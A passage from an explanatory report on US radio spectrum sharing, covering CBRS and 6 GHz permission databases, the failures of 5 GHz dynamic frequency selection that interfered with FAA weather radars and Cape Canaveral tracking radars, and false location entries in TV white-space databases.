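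If a sensor cannot determine whether a radar is present, the operator must activate the protection area as if one were. This rule favours the navy when evidence is missing, but it can disrupt service in a storm. In September 2026 Hurricane Lowell was approaching Hawaii, and Federated Wireless, which runs both a database and sensors, expected power cuts to disable sensors there. The rule would then have disconnected about 500 base stations and thousands of customers, some of whom would need the service to follow warnings or restore water and electricity. The FCC's *Federated Wireless, Inc. Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver of Citizens Broadband Radio* (2026) allowed the company to treat four protection areas as inactive while the sensors were cut off, until 18 September at the latest. The company still had to activate an area immediately if the FCC, NTIA or the military told it to.

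The FCC's order cites 18 earlier severe-weather waivers since September 2022, so regulators have repeatedly suspended the automatic safeguard when keeping it in place would have harmed the public most. During a waiver, protection depends on an official noticing a conflict and contacting the operator.

Sensors are less useful at military test ranges, where staff usually know in advance when they will need a frequency. The Defense Department reserves time for these sites through a scheduling portal. The FCC's *Promoting Investment in the 3550-3700 MHz Band* (2023) approved TARDyS3, a calendar-based portal that replaced a manual one and sends bookings to the databases automatically. The military runs the portal, so the FCC had to waive its ban on connections to military systems. NTIA had argued that the new portal would be more secure and reliable than the old one.

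### Automated frequency coordination at 6 GHz

Incumbents in the 6 GHz band are mostly stationary, as they are in the television channels. Many are microwave links, pairs of dishes that carry data between towers for utilities, telephone companies and emergency services. When the FCC opened the band to unlicensed devices in 2020, it let low-power indoor Wi-Fi equipment operate without consulting a database. Standard-power Wi-Fi access points, including outdoor ones, may use parts of the band but must first consult an automated frequency coordination (AFC) system.

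The access point sends the AFC system its location, antenna height, FCC identifier and serial number. The system calculates how strongly the access point's signal would reach nearby microwave receivers, then returns a list of frequencies with a maximum power for each. An access point behind a hill might be allowed full power on a frequency that an access point directly between two microwave dishes may not use at all.

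An access point must renew this list at least once a day. If it fails to make contact one day, it may continue until 11:59 p.m. the following day and must then stop until it reconnects. A new microwave link takes planning and appears in the licence records, so the system does not need coastal sensors or one-minute heartbeats. A permission that lasted until the next evening would not protect a mobile radar.

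### Why each radio cannot keep the limit by itself

Interference adds up at the receiver, so limiting each transmitter does not guarantee a limit on the total. CBRS rules therefore set some limits on the combined signal from all stations. At a satellite earth station in the band, the combined signal from every CBRS station on its frequency within 150 km must not exceed −129 dBm in each megahertz.

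Suppose that four base stations surround such a dish. Each one's signal reaches it at −134 dBm per megahertz, 5 decibels below the limit. A decibel is a logarithmic unit, so the powers have to be converted before they can be added. A signal 5 decibels below the limit has 10<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 32%, of the permitted power:

| Stations transmitting | Share of the permitted power | Combined signal per MHz |
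|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | −134.0 dBm |
| 2 | 63% | −131.0 dBm |
| 3 | 95% | −129.2 dBm |
| 4 | 126% | −128.0 dBm |

Each station alone stays well within the limit, but the fourth pushes the total over it. The owners could not have prevented this by being careful, because a base station cannot detect a receive-only dish by listening, and it cannot measure what the other three stations contribute at the dish. A database that holds all four registrations can calculate the total before it approves the fourth grant. It can then offer another channel or allow the station about a sixth of its proposed power, which would use up the remaining 5% of the limit.

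The four stations may also use different databases. Each database would have only part of the list, so they could approve requests that together break the limit. The rules therefore require database operators to share the information they need to coordinate their stations. Their systems exchange files of registrations and grants, which engineers call full activity dumps.

The result depends on what the calculation assumes about the stations. For federal radars, the databases originally assumed every station transmitted at full power all the time. In 2024 the FCC approved a revised model, which assumes that a base station transmits 80% of the time, because it takes turns with the phones it serves, and that its network carries 20% of its full load. Together, these assumptions reduce the power counted for each station to 16% of full power, a drop of 8 decibels. If nothing else changes, about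 six times as many stations fit under the same limit.

The revised model also uses median estimates of how much hills and, for many low antennas, buildings weaken a signal. Real losses are smaller than the median about half the time. Across hundreds of stations, these errors should largely cancel, but they might not where a few strong stations dominate the total or many networks are busy at once. The model allows better use of the band than the old assumption did, but it gives the navy a smaller margin for error.

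### How an operator gets certified

The FCC certifies database operators in consultation with NTIA and the military. An applicant first submits a written proposal explaining how its system will perform each required function. If officials accept the proposal, the applicant receives conditional approval, then undergoes laboratory tests and a limited commercial trial.

This can take years, as it did for Nokia. The FCC conditionally approved Nokia's application in May 2021. Nokia chose to have its system tested by the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, NTIA's research laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, which finished in December 2022. In July 2024, the FCC accepted the test results and approved the trial plan. Nokia announced the start of the trial in March 2025, ran it for the required 30 days and submitted its report in June. The FCC certified the system for five years on 15 December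 2025 (*Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology Approve Spectrum Access*, 2025).

The process had taken four years and seven months, almost as long as the term. About eight months of that passed between the trial's approval and its start, so regulators were not responsible for the whole delay. RED Technologies, which received conditional approval on the same day as Nokia, was certified in September 2023. It does not run its own sensors. The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology Approve Spectrum Access* (2023) also records tests to confirm that RED's database worked with another company's.

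The laboratory tests rely on work by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. According to NIST's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service*, its researchers led the development of the tests for protecting federal radars and wrote a reference implementation, a program that does the standard protection calculation. A common standard helps because competing databases have to reach consistent decisions about the same radar. But a mistaken assumption in the standard could affect every certified database, and testing against that standard would not reveal the mistake.

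Outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding the tests were, because Nokia requested confidential treatment for its laboratory report, trial plan and trial results, and RED made similar requests. A 30-day trial in a limited area also cannot cover every situation that will arise in five years of operation. The FCC partly makes up for this by requiring operators to report substantive changes to their systems, show that a changed system still complies before using new features, and submit to more tests if asked. It can revoke the certification at any time if the operator breaks the rules.

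Renewal is much less demanding than initial certification. An operator must certify that it meets its obligations at least 14 days before its term ends. Key Bridge Wireless, whose first term ended on 9 March 2026, filed in January. The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology Announce Certification Renewal* (2026) extended its term to March 2031 after officials reviewed that filing and earlier information, again in consultation with NTIA and the military. The notice came two weeks after the old term expired and describes no new laboratory test or trial. Key Bridge must tell the FCC about important changes in its ownership or finances. If a database fails commercially, its customers can be left without permission to transmit.

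By March 2026 the FCC had approved eight operators, and six were still in business. Google, one of the six, has since stopped accepting customers ahead of its exit in 2027, according to *Google Exiting CBRS Spectrum Management* (Neenan, 2026). Under the rules, an operator that does not continue after its term must securely transfer its records and list of registered stations to another approved operator, and it may charge a reasonable price for the transfer.

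### What the operating record shows

CBRS has grown both near the protected radars and away from them. In July 2024, 198,864 of the roughly 400,000 active base stations were in counties that a protection area affects, according to Boulware and Romaniello. In 2023 these counties gained 46,583 stations, and all other counties gained 31,482. The possibility of losing a channel to the navy has evidently not kept operators away from these counties. About two-thirds of all stations were in rural areas, and 82.7% of US counties had at least one channel in use.

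The evidence on interference is encouraging but incomplete. At the Technology Policy Institute's panel in 2026, Mary Claire York of NCTA, the cable industry's association, said that users had shared the band with the navy "with no interference instances". NCTA's members have an interest in that conclusion because they want to keep using the band. The navy may also experience interference without identifying its source, or may not discuss it publicly.

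Independent measurements could show how often the databases meet the 300-second limit. NIST describes a five-year government project to assess how well CBRS shares the band with military radar. *NASCTN CBRS SEA High-Fidelity Data Products for ML-Based Signal Classification* (Sanders and Schumann, 2026) reports that the project has collected more than 20 sensor-years of data, with sensors near Norfolk, San Diego and the Marine Corps base at Camp Pendleton. The team also worked with the military to operate radars deliberately and measured how the base stations responded, from the radar signal to the cleared channel. The presentation confirms that the system responded but gives no times, so it does not establish how often the databases met the limit.

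The project will not test compliance with every rule either. NASCTN, the government test network that runs it, says it dropped direct validation of the CBRS rules because the additional data it had counted on never became available, and it now studies the behaviour of the system as a whole (NASCTN, 2024). The databases have worked at scale for years without a publicly known failure to protect the navy, but the public evidence is too weak to give a failure rate.

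Protection can also restrict other users more than the incumbent needs. The 2024 changes shrank the protection zones and reduced the estimated interference from each station. Telecompetitor, a trade publication, reported that three agencies had studied the effect on naval operations and concluded that the zones could shrink. The OnGo Alliance's *CBRS Update* (2025) estimates that the changes gave 72 million more people access to the band without interruptions for federal users, for a total of 240 million. The alliance represents the industry, but even if its figure is somewhat high, the original model had restricted service for tens of millions of people to keep a safety margin that the agencies later judged unnecessary.

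Licence prices show the cost of sharing less clearly. In the CBRS auction, bidders paid 22 cents per megahertz per person covered, against 73 or 74 cents in the neighbouring 3.45 GHz band. Paroma Sanyal, an economist at the consultancy Brattle, told the panel that the CBRS price understates the band's value because it leaves out the benefits of many small networks. In earlier research she had attributed the gap less to sharing itself than to uncertainty about the interference rules and about how priority and free users would affect each other. Tom Power of BigStar criticised the band's placement and its low power limits. He said higher power on fewer towers could have provided broader coverage more efficiently, particularly in rural areas.

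### The rules in 2026

The FCC proposed a broad review of the CBRS rules in August 2024 but had not issued a decision by the time of the 2026 panel, where Arpan Sura of the FCC said the agency had more immediate goals. One open question is whether to allow higher power. Networks would then need fewer towers, but each tower would use up more of the total interference that the databases can permit, leaving less room for its neighbours. Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* (2026) reports that existing users oppose the change and also fear that the government will auction part of the band.

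That fear has some basis in law. In July 2025 Congress ordered the government to find at least 800 MHz of spectrum between 1.3 and 10.5 GHz to auction. As Westling explains, the law excluded two contested federal bands but gave neither CBRS nor the 6 GHz Wi-Fi band the same protection. The Trump administration has said it wants to keep the whole 6 GHz band for Wi-Fi.

In January 2026 the FCC created a category of unlicensed 6 GHz devices called geofenced variable power devices, which may operate outdoors and at higher power than the low-power devices it had authorised earlier (NAPCO, *FCC Issues Fourth Report and Order and Third Further Notice*, 2026). A geofence is a boundary on a digital map, which a device can use to avoid certain frequencies in certain places. Westling expects headsets and wearable devices to be among the main uses. These move with their owners, so their permissions have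 to stay correct as their location changes.

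## Why did certified radios still interfere with radar?

In parts of the 5 GHz band, each Wi-Fi or outdoor internet network must find government radars by listening for them, under a rule called dynamic frequency selection (DFS). It has no database to consult. The FCC certified the first DFS device in August 2006, ten years after it first proposed unlicensed networks at 5 GHz. By early 2009, certified devices were interfering with radars that warn aircraft of dangerous winds near airports.

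### How the FCC certifies a device

A laboratory tests a sample of each new model for the manufacturer, following the FCC's published procedures. When a technology is unfamiliar, the FCC does the tests itself. Once it is confident that laboratories understand the procedures, it lets private organisations called Telecommunication Certification Bodies approve models, as Sanders and colleagues explain. Approved units carry a label with an FCC identifier. The manufacturer needs a new approval only after a major change, such as a different antenna or amplifier. New firmware generally does not require one.

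To test DFS, the laboratory sends simulated radar pulses to the device while it carries ordinary data, and checks whether it leaves the channel in time. The laboratory repeats this hundreds of times with several types of pulse. The 80% standard that Ginsberg and colleagues cite is a combined score across these types, and each type also has its own minimum. The test allows a device to miss some bursts because it listens only between its own transmissions. A real radar keeps sending pulses, so the device should soon get another chance to detect it.

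### What a DFS device must do

| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Before using a channel | Listen for 60 seconds without transmitting |
| While using it | Keep listening, and react to any radar signal of at least −62 dBm per MHz (−64 dBm for devices that radiate 200 milliwatts or more) |
| After detecting a radar | Leave the channel within 10 seconds |
| During those 10 seconds | Transmit for at most 200 milliseconds at first and about 60 milliseconds over the remaining time |
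| After leaving | Stay away for 30 minutes, then listen for 60 seconds before returning |

The network's central station, or access point, uses the 260 milliseconds of transmission mainly to direct the other devices to a new channel. It is also the only device that has to check for radar. Government and industry agreed on this to keep customers' units cheap, but a customer's unit on a hilltop might have a clear path to a radar that the access point in the valley cannot detect. Sanders and colleagues did not know of a case where this had happened.

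Government engineers based the detection threshold on measurements of radar receivers, which showed that radars begin to lose targets when interference reaches a quarter of the power of the receiver's own electronic noise. A signal fades by the same amount in both directions between two points, so the strength of a radar's signal at a device indicates how strong the device's signal will be at the radar. The engineers set the threshold at the level where the device's signal would begin to make the radar lose targets.

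### The interference at San Juan

The radars affected in 2009 belong to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then had them at 45 airports. They detect wind shear, an abrupt change in wind that can bring down an aircraft as it lands or takes off. *Case Study* (Carroll, Sanders and colleagues, 2010), the first of three reports on the investigation, cites at least 32 accidents and incidents between 1964 and 1986 in which wind shear played a part. In total, more than 600 people died in them. The interference appeared on the radar's display as blacked-out wedges, which could hide the weather in those directions.

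San Juan, Puerto Rico, had the worst problem. The land is mountainous, so internet providers had put many radio links on hills and tall buildings, often in direct view of the radar. A team from NTIA, the FAA and the FCC spent two weeks there in March 2009 and found interference from ten directions. The engineers took apart some of the radar's receiver and measured the signals at three points inside it. In nine directions the source was 5 GHz data equipment, and in the tenth it was a cruise ship emitting broadband noise.

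The team then looked for the devices on rooftops and towers. One provider agreed to retune a device from 5600 to 5590 MHz, and within minutes the wedge in that direction disappeared.

Measurements ruled out a weak radar signal as the cause. At the devices' locations, the signal was at least 40 decibels above the detection threshold, or 10,000 times as strong as it needed to be. On one rooftop more than 8 miles away, it stayed above the threshold almost all the time, even when the main beam pointed out to sea, because a radar antenna also leaks some energy to the sides and back.

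Local providers lent the team three models to test. One completed its 60-second check on the radar's frequency, detected nothing and began to transmit. It took three minutes to detect the radar in one trial and five in another. With its antenna facing away from the radar, it had still not detected the signal after 15 minutes. Yet an apparently identical unit detected the FCC's test signal every time. The second model had no FCC label, detected neither the radar nor the test signal, and had a menu option for switching DFS off. The third detected the test signal, but the team could not arrange to test it against the radar.

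### Test signals that did not match the radars

Three models are a small sample, so the engineers tested more of them later that year at NTIA's laboratory in Boulder. The FCC's test signal for the weather radar was a burst of 18 pulses, always 1,428 microseconds apart. The real radar uses more than 20 different spacings, from 518 to 3,066 microseconds, and changes them as its antenna tilts. Carroll, Sanders and colleagues (2011), in *Case Study*, the second report, give the share of bursts that each device detected, usually out of 30. These are the results for five of the models:

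| Device | FCC test signal | Radar pulses 518 µs apart | 838 or 898 µs apart | 3,066 µs apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer A, model 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Manufacturer A, model 3 | 100% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Manufacturer A, model 4 | 100% | 0% | 66% | 43% |
| Manufacturer F, model 1 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Manufacturer G, model 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The certification test required a device to detect 60% of these FCC bursts. All five devices easily passed, but three would have missed the real radar much of the time.

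The engineers checked the laboratory results in Oklahoma City, where the FAA has a radar that no airport depends on. They put seven models on a warehouse roof about three miles from the radar. Five detected it reliably, though one of these did so only with new firmware its manufacturer had written for the tests. DFS could therefore work with this radar, but the certification test did not distinguish devices that could detect it from devices that could not. The third report, *Case Study* (Carroll, Sanders and colleagues, 2012), notes that only a minority of DFS devices had caused interference in San Juan.

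Government engineers had seen a warning of this when they tested prototypes in 2004. Most of the detection programs recognised only the specific signals in the draft test procedure. The government asked for randomly varied signals, and manufacturers objected. The final procedure included some, but the signal representing the weather radar stayed fixed. Some manufacturers' engineers also seem to have believed that the band contained only one type of radar and that they only had to detect that one.

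The third report describes a replacement that the FCC, NTIA and industry developed together. Half of the 30 trials use spacings from the radar's actual list, and the other half use random spacings across the same range. A manufacturer can no longer pass with a device that recognises only one pattern, and devices are more likely to detect the radar if the FAA later changes its pulses.

The original rules also let a device move just one channel to avoid a radar. Newer Wi-Fi equipment uses wider channels and spreads more energy into neighbouring frequencies, so it could still interfere with the radar after moving. Engineers could not measure how far the energy spread until manufacturers had built the devices, and manufacturers were waiting for the rules before building them.

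### The radars that track rockets

A different mismatch between the certification tests and the radars left those at Cape Canaveral exposed to interference. These radars follow rockets during launch, and each pulse has to reach the rocket and return before the next one leaves. For a rocket 500 nautical miles away, the round trip takes about 6.2 milliseconds, so the radar sends only about 160 pulses a second. The tests went down to only about 300. The radars also have faster modes, of up to 1,280 pulses a second, but the launch ranges rarely use them. Sanders and colleagues suspect that whoever reviewed the radars' characteristics saw those modes and assumed that DFS devices would detect the radars.

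Radar operators tried to trigger DFS by aiming their main beam at the interfering devices, but none of the devices changed channel. The interference can pull a radar's antenna away from the rocket it is following. If the rocket's satellite-based tracking also failed, safety officers could lose all tracking and might have to destroy a rocket that is flying normally. Sanders and colleagues describe this as a risk, not as something that has happened.

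By 2019, investigators had documented interference cases in the low hundreds at the Cape. Some operators moved their devices off the radar's frequency when asked, but the devices lost their settings in a power cut and restarted on the old channel. In other cases, one operator left the channel and another soon started using it. Staff at the Cape estimated that about 90% of the problem was in a neighbouring part of the band where the FCC has never required DFS, so better test signals could fix only about a tenth of it.

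### Settings and antennas that operators changed

Some operators disabled DFS on purpose. Manufacturers sold the same hardware in many countries, with a menu for selecting the country. Most countries had no DFS rule, so an American operator who selected Brazil, for example, could skip the 60-second silence and never have to change channels. Word spread quickly among operators.

Others replaced the antenna that came with the device. A dish with a narrow beam could reach customers in canyons or on mountaintops, but the laboratory had certified the device with a weaker antenna.

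Even an operator who followed the manual could weaken DFS. Manufacturer A let operators choose how a device divided its time between transmitting and listening. In the certification test, devices transmitted 45% of the time and listened for the other 55%, and at that setting one of the manufacturer's models detected every test burst. The manual suggested transmitting 75% of the time, which cut detection to 40%, too low to pass certification. At 95%, the highest setting the menu allowed, the device detected none of the bursts.

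### Firmware that nobody retested

In 2008, before the FAA reported any interference, NTIA and the FCC found a certified product that had stopped detecting radar. The manufacturer had changed the firmware after certification and accidentally disabled DFS.

In the Boulder tests, a device from manufacturer C missed the FCC's test signal and all 24 of the weather radar's pulse patterns. An earlier version of its firmware had passed certification, and the model number and FCC identifier had not changed since. Earlier that year in San Juan, a unit of the same model had consistently detected the test signal. The FCC contacted the manufacturer, which supplied new firmware, and the device then detected all 24 patterns.

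Nobody seems to have been trying to cheat in either case. The engineers who write firmware updates usually have no equipment for imitating radar, so they cannot check whether a change has broken DFS. Manufacturers release updates often, and many devices stay in use for ten years or more. Repeating the full test after each update would be slow and expensive, and regulators decided it was neither practical nor necessary. According to Sanders and colleagues, the only sure way to learn whether an update has broken DFS is to release it and wait for complaints.

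### Devices that had no certification for the band

Some of the equipment that interfered with radar had never passed a DFS test. Operators imported transmitters, mainly from Europe and China, or retuned devices certified for a neighbouring part of the band. TV Technology's *FCC Fines AT&T $25,000 for Errant Broadband Transmitter* reports one such case, in which FCC agents traced interference at 5605 MHz to an AT&T device in San Juan. The device was certified only for 5735 to 5840 MHz and could not perform DFS.

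Opening the band to legal devices may have attracted illegal ones, since illegal devices had been rare or unknown there before. But Sanders and colleagues are cautious about this explanation, because radios that owners could retune through software were becoming common in the same years and might have spread into the band anyway.

### How the FCC responded

The FCC suspended new DFS certifications for nearly three years while engineers investigated. The suspension gave manufacturers and internet providers a strong reason to cooperate, and the industry began to police its own installations. The FCC also ordered manufacturers to lock the country setting on devices sold in the US, required devices to listen across more of their channel, and changed a measurement method, which made the limit on stray emissions about 10 decibels stricter.

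Operators got clearer instructions too. The FCC's *TDWR and U-NII Devices* (2012) warns that a device loses its certified status if someone defeats its DFS or fits an antenna that its certification doesn't cover. Anyone using such equipment within 35 km of a weather radar must take special care when choosing a frequency.

In 2014 the FCC went further and required manufacturers to secure the software of all devices in these 5 GHz bands against unauthorised modification. Locking the country menu does little if an owner can install software that unlocks it. Sanders and colleagues mention third-party firmware written to make compliant devices break the rules.

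### The objection to locked software

A router's firmware controls much more than its radio. Volunteers maintain free replacements, such as OpenWrt and DD-WRT, which can add functions or fix security flaws after the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. In 2015, FCC guidance for manufacturers asked how they prevented people from installing third-party firmware and named DD-WRT as an example. Critics feared that manufacturers would lock the whole router, because that is easier than protecting only the part that controls the radio. A group of engineers that included Vint Cerf, one of the internet's original designers, urged the FCC instead to require manufacturers to publish their source code and fix security flaws promptly.

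Julius Knapp, the FCC's chief engineer, replied in November 2015 that the agency did not intend to ban open-source firmware. The FCC rewrote its guidance to ask manufacturers how they prevent changes that would take a radio outside its certified limits, which left owners free to change everything else.

The critics' fear was still reasonable. TP-Link, a large router manufacturer, began to block third-party firmware, citing the FCC's rules. In August 2016 it agreed to pay $200,000 to settle a separate FCC case over a country setting on some of its routers that had let American users exceed the power limits at 2.4 GHz. In the settlement, it also promised to work with open-source developers and chip manufacturers so that customers could install other firmware. The FCC's position is workable if the radio's limits are in a component that the rest of the firmware cannot change. But designing such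 a component costs money, and a manufacturer that does not want to pay for it can still comply by locking all of the firmware.

### Fines and later cases

Finding an interfering device takes a lot of work. In the Oklahoma City tests, a single transmitter produced wedges in several directions on the radar's display, and sometimes none in the transmitter's own direction. Many devices broadcast a network name, which helped investigators at San Juan and the Cape, but the rules do not require devices to do so.

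Sanders and colleagues list 53 FCC enforcement actions related to DFS from 2007 to September 2019, 22 of which concern companies in Puerto Rico. The list covers fewer than 53 separate offences because it often includes both a proposed fine and the final order in the same case. Most actions are against internet providers, though a few are settlements with manufacturers, including Motorola.

A typical fine was $25,000. CommLawBlog's *Use of unlicensed transmitter on non-certified frequency* explains how the FCC reached that figure for AT&T. The base fine was $5,000 for using equipment outside its certification and $10,000 for operating without a licence, and the FCC doubled the second amount because AT&T is large and profitable. The article accepts that some penalty was necessary but calls the charge of operating without a licence a stretch, because no licence existed for what AT&T was doing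 at that frequency.

Smaller companies sometimes paid less. TV Technology's *FCC Cites Skybeam for FAA 5 GHz Radar Interference* reports a $12,000 fine for interference with the radar that serves Denver's airport. The largest fine proposed in the cases described here was $202,000, against the internet provider Towerstream in 2013. Lung's *Towerstream Cited for FAA Radar Interference* reports that the FCC had been tracing complaints to the company since 2009. Halm's *FCC Increases Penalties for Alleged Interference Arising from Use of Wireless Devices* (2013) adds that Towerstream had assured the agency it had solved the problem, but the interference with radars in New York and Florida continued. The case was settled in 2016.

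Fines did not end the problem in San Juan. In August 2019, ten years after the first investigation, the FCC proposed fining three local providers $25,000 each for interference with the same radar. Next TV's *FCC Cites WISPs for Alleged Interference with Weather Systems* reports that the FCC said this was the maximum fine for the alleged offence. With the maximum so low, a provider might treat the risk of a fine as a business cost if disabling DFS brings in enough customers.

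Enforcement against providers continued after that list ends. *FCC Enforcement Monitor ~ May 2020* (Flick, Kessler and Wood, 2020) reports another proposed fine of $25,000 for a wireless internet provider whose equipment had caused interference. More recently, the FCC has used its powers over radio equipment for national security. Its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture and Order* (2026) proposes a $25,000 fine for WaveGo Tech, which had failed to answer questions about whether it sold equipment on a government list of security risks.

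### What the government engineers learned

Sanders and colleagues think that DFS prevents most harmful interference at most times and places. They give no failure rate to support this, and they have a stake in DFS because they worked on it from its early development. They are nevertheless frank in their eleven lessons about what went wrong.

The government must keep testing devices for as long as anyone sells them, because certification cannot reveal what later firmware or a determined operator will do. It must also look for devices that were never certified. This work requires permanent laboratories and trained engineers, and the designers of DFS did not foresee how much enforcement it would need. NTIA's laboratory buys devices from ordinary shops so that manufacturers cannot choose which units it tests, but in 2019 it could test only a handful a year. It could not afford some professional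 models, which cost more than $3,000 each.

Manufacturers tend to build devices that only just meet the requirements, so a weak test lets through the devices most likely to cause interference. Regulators may not discover the weakness until many models have passed. Testers should check every menu on a device for ways to switch off protections, because some operators will do so even when they expect a fine.

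The engineers also advise regulators to expect developing a new sharing method to take about a decade, set aside money for the interference its first use will probably cause, and be ready to change the method afterwards. Some of its settings will remain unknown until manufacturers build real devices. Meeting in person can prevent other mistakes. Manufacturers' engineers struggled for years with written descriptions of radar signals, but got their prototypes working reasonably well soon after they saw the test pulses in Boulder.

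In hindsight, Sanders and colleagues would have introduced the first commercial devices at only a few sites close to radars, used those sites to correct the certification tests, and then opened the market. They concede that such trials take time and money, and that companies and regulators usually want to deploy new technology as quickly and cheaply as possible.

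## What happened when the databases held false information?

A radio that uses a permission database does not have to detect other users of the band, so it avoids the failures that affected DFS. But the database needs the radio's location. Until the FCC changed the rule in 2019, the installer of a fixed white-space device could type in its coordinates. If the coordinates were wrong, the database could apply the correct rule and still allow a transmission that the rule forbade.

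Suppose a company in Los Angeles wants a wireless link between two offices. In 2015 Google's search tool showed no free television channels in most of the city, according to TV Technology's *NAB Petitions FCC to Shut Down White Space Database*, so the company would probably get no channels if it registered honestly. It instead enters the coordinates of a farm in Idaho. The database confirms that the FCC has approved the model, correctly calculates that no station near the farm uses channel 30, and lists that channel as available. The device then transmits on channel 30 in Los Angeles, where people are watching a station on that channel. The next day it sends the same coordinates and gets the same result. If viewers complain, investigators who search the database for devices in Los Angeles won't find this one.

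A typing mistake can have the same effect. A tenth of a degree of latitude is about 11 km, so one wrong digit can cause an error more than 200 times the 50 metres the rules allow. As with SRI's checker for military radios, whoever requests permission also supplies the evidence for it.

### What the broadcasters found

The FCC required database operators to publish the registrations of fixed white-space devices. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), which represents US radio and television stations, checked the accuracy of these records. Bruce Franca, an NAB vice president who had spent 33 years as an engineer at the FCC, reviewed them on eleven dates between May 2014 and March 2015. He looked for missing or obviously false entries, and looked up suspicious coordinates on online maps to see whether a fixed device could plausibly be there.

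NAB's *Emergency Motion for Suspension of Operations and Petition for Rulemaking* (2015) reported false or missing information in all nine required fields, although it lists only eight. Contact names included "John Doe" and "Sue Q. Public", and serial numbers included "Dan" and "test". One device had a dummy FCC identifier that the agency used to test its own software.

In one of the reviews, more than a third of the devices had false or very doubtful locations. One was listed 30 miles from Quito, Ecuador, and another in the Atlantic, about 500 miles off Cameroon. Several dozen were listed at a single family home. The databases also differed, although their operators had to synchronise them every day. On 10 March 2015, two of them listed 558 fixed devices and another listed 621.

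NAB suggested that users might be reluctant to reveal where they were, might want more channels than their real location allowed, or might be lazy. Franca's method could not distinguish between these reasons. It would also have missed a user who cheated carefully by entering the coordinates of a plausible rooftop in another town.

The petition put much of the blame on the rule that let a "professional installer" supply the coordinates. The FCC expected this person to have experience installing radios and to charge for the service, but it had declined to set any requirements. "You can become a professional installer by installing it," said Rick Kaplan, NAB's general counsel. One manufacturer had put its installer manual online for anyone to download.

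### The technology companies' reply

NAB had its own interest in the matter. Eggerton's *FCC Denies NAB Petition to Revoke White Spaces Certification* describes NAB as "never a big fan" of white-space use, and Next TV's *NAB on TV White Spaces* reports that it told FCC engineers the whole idea was a failing experiment. Its petition asked the FCC to suspend the databases and postpone a proposal to expand white-space use. NAB insisted that it opposed only loose rules, not white-space devices themselves.

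Google wanted the FCC to dismiss the petition. It argued that the strange entries were probably left over from tests by manufacturers and database operators, according to Fierce Network's *Google takes NAB to task over emergency petition tv white space database*. It also said that the databases did not use names or serial numbers to choose channels, and that NAB could not point to any viewer or broadcaster who had suffered interference.

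Good evidence suggests that some entries were tests. At one point more than 80 devices had the contact name "Meld test", and Meld Technology makes white-space devices. TV Technology counted 53 entries, about a tenth of all registrations, under the name "lin sun" at an address in San Jose. NAB itself noted that "lin sun" was the sample name in the software for that type of device. The list of recipients in NAB's *Reply of the National Association of Broadcasters to Oppositions to Its Petition* (2015) gives the same San Jose address for Adaptrum, another manufacturer.

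Other parts of the industry's defence were weaker. The Wireless Innovation Alliance, an industry group, said that most white-space devices found their location by GPS, according to Telecompetitor's *Wireless Stakeholders Defend Against Alleged TV White Spaces Database Flaws*. A year later the FCC said that most fixed devices in use could not determine their own location. The absence of complaints also proves little with only about 550 devices registered nationwide. NAB pointed out that a viewer who loses a channel is unlikely to suspect one of them. Contact details do not affect which channels a device gets, but the FCC needs them to reach the person responsible for interference.

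At the FCC's request, the database operators deleted more than 60 registrations, over a tenth of the total. Two months after its petition, NAB still found a device registered in the middle of Lake Michigan and a new one registered to "John Doe" in a field on the Kansas-Oklahoma border.

The petition and the replies to it do not establish that anyone had deliberately used a false location to get an occupied channel. But this was a realistic possibility, because some operators of 5 GHz equipment had selected a foreign country to avoid the radar rules.

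### What automatic location fixed

In July 2015 several manufacturers, which together had made about 95% of the white-space devices in use, joined NAB in proposing that every fixed device determine its own location. Manufacturers had earlier objected to the cost, which they estimated at $50 per device at the sales volumes of the time, plus at least $125,000 for each company to redesign its equipment. But the devices sold for between $1,000 and $5,000, so the $50 would have added at most 5% to the price.

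By then, the FCC had reviewed the databases itself. NAB's *Comments of the National Association of Broadcasters* quotes the agency's finding of "numerous instances" of questionable location data. The FCC proposed the change in *Unlicensed White Space Devices* (2016) and adopted it in March 2019, four years after the petition.

Under the new rule, explained in the FCC's *Unlicensed White Space Devices* (2019), a fixed device must determine its own coordinates and send them to the database automatically. It must check them at least once a day and register again if it has moved more than 50 metres. The company in Los Angeles could no longer type in the coordinates of a farm in Idaho. It would have to tamper with the device or feed it a false location signal, which is much harder.

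Satellite positioning often fails deep inside a building, so the FCC lets a device get its coordinates over a wired or wireless connection from a separate unit, such as a GPS receiver elsewhere in the building. NAB objected that someone could relay a wireless signal and leave the two units tens of miles apart. The FCC requires a secure connection to a unit approved for use with that device. This prevents an unapproved unit from supplying the coordinates, but security alone does not ensure that the approved unit is nearby.

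Installers may still type in the antenna's height, because satellite positioning is less accurate vertically. NAB had used Google's database to compare heights of 10 and 30 metres in 40 city centres, and found the same channels available at both heights in 35 of them. But Detroit had nine channels available at 10 metres and only four at 30 metres, so an installer there could gain five channels by reporting a 30-metre antenna as 10 metres high.

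Owners of older devices may keep using them without automatic location. The FCC set no end date because there were few such devices and it thought they were unlikely to cause interference. It also rejected NAB's request that devices report which channel and power they actually use, since manufacturers must already show that a device obeys the database's limits before it can be certified.

The FCC did less about false contact details. In 2016 it proposed that databases confirm each registrant's email address and telephone number before providing service. It dropped the idea in 2019, saying that operators would have to redesign their systems and that customers might have to wait for service. It also said that operators had already begun to reject clearly erroneous entries.

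NAB had also wanted penalties for database operators who failed to correct false data promptly. The FCC saw no need for new enforcement rules, because existing rules already made operators responsible for verifying, correcting and removing inaccurate data. In 2019 the commission made the person who controls a device, and can switch it off, responsible for the accuracy of its registration.

### Nominet's wrong station data

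A device that reports its location correctly can still get a wrong answer if the database lists the wrong channels for television stations. In June 2018 the FCC provisionally chose Nominet, the company that runs the .uk internet domain, to operate a white-space database, subject to a 45-day public trial. Nearly a thousand US television stations were due to change channels over the next few years, so their database records needed frequent updates.

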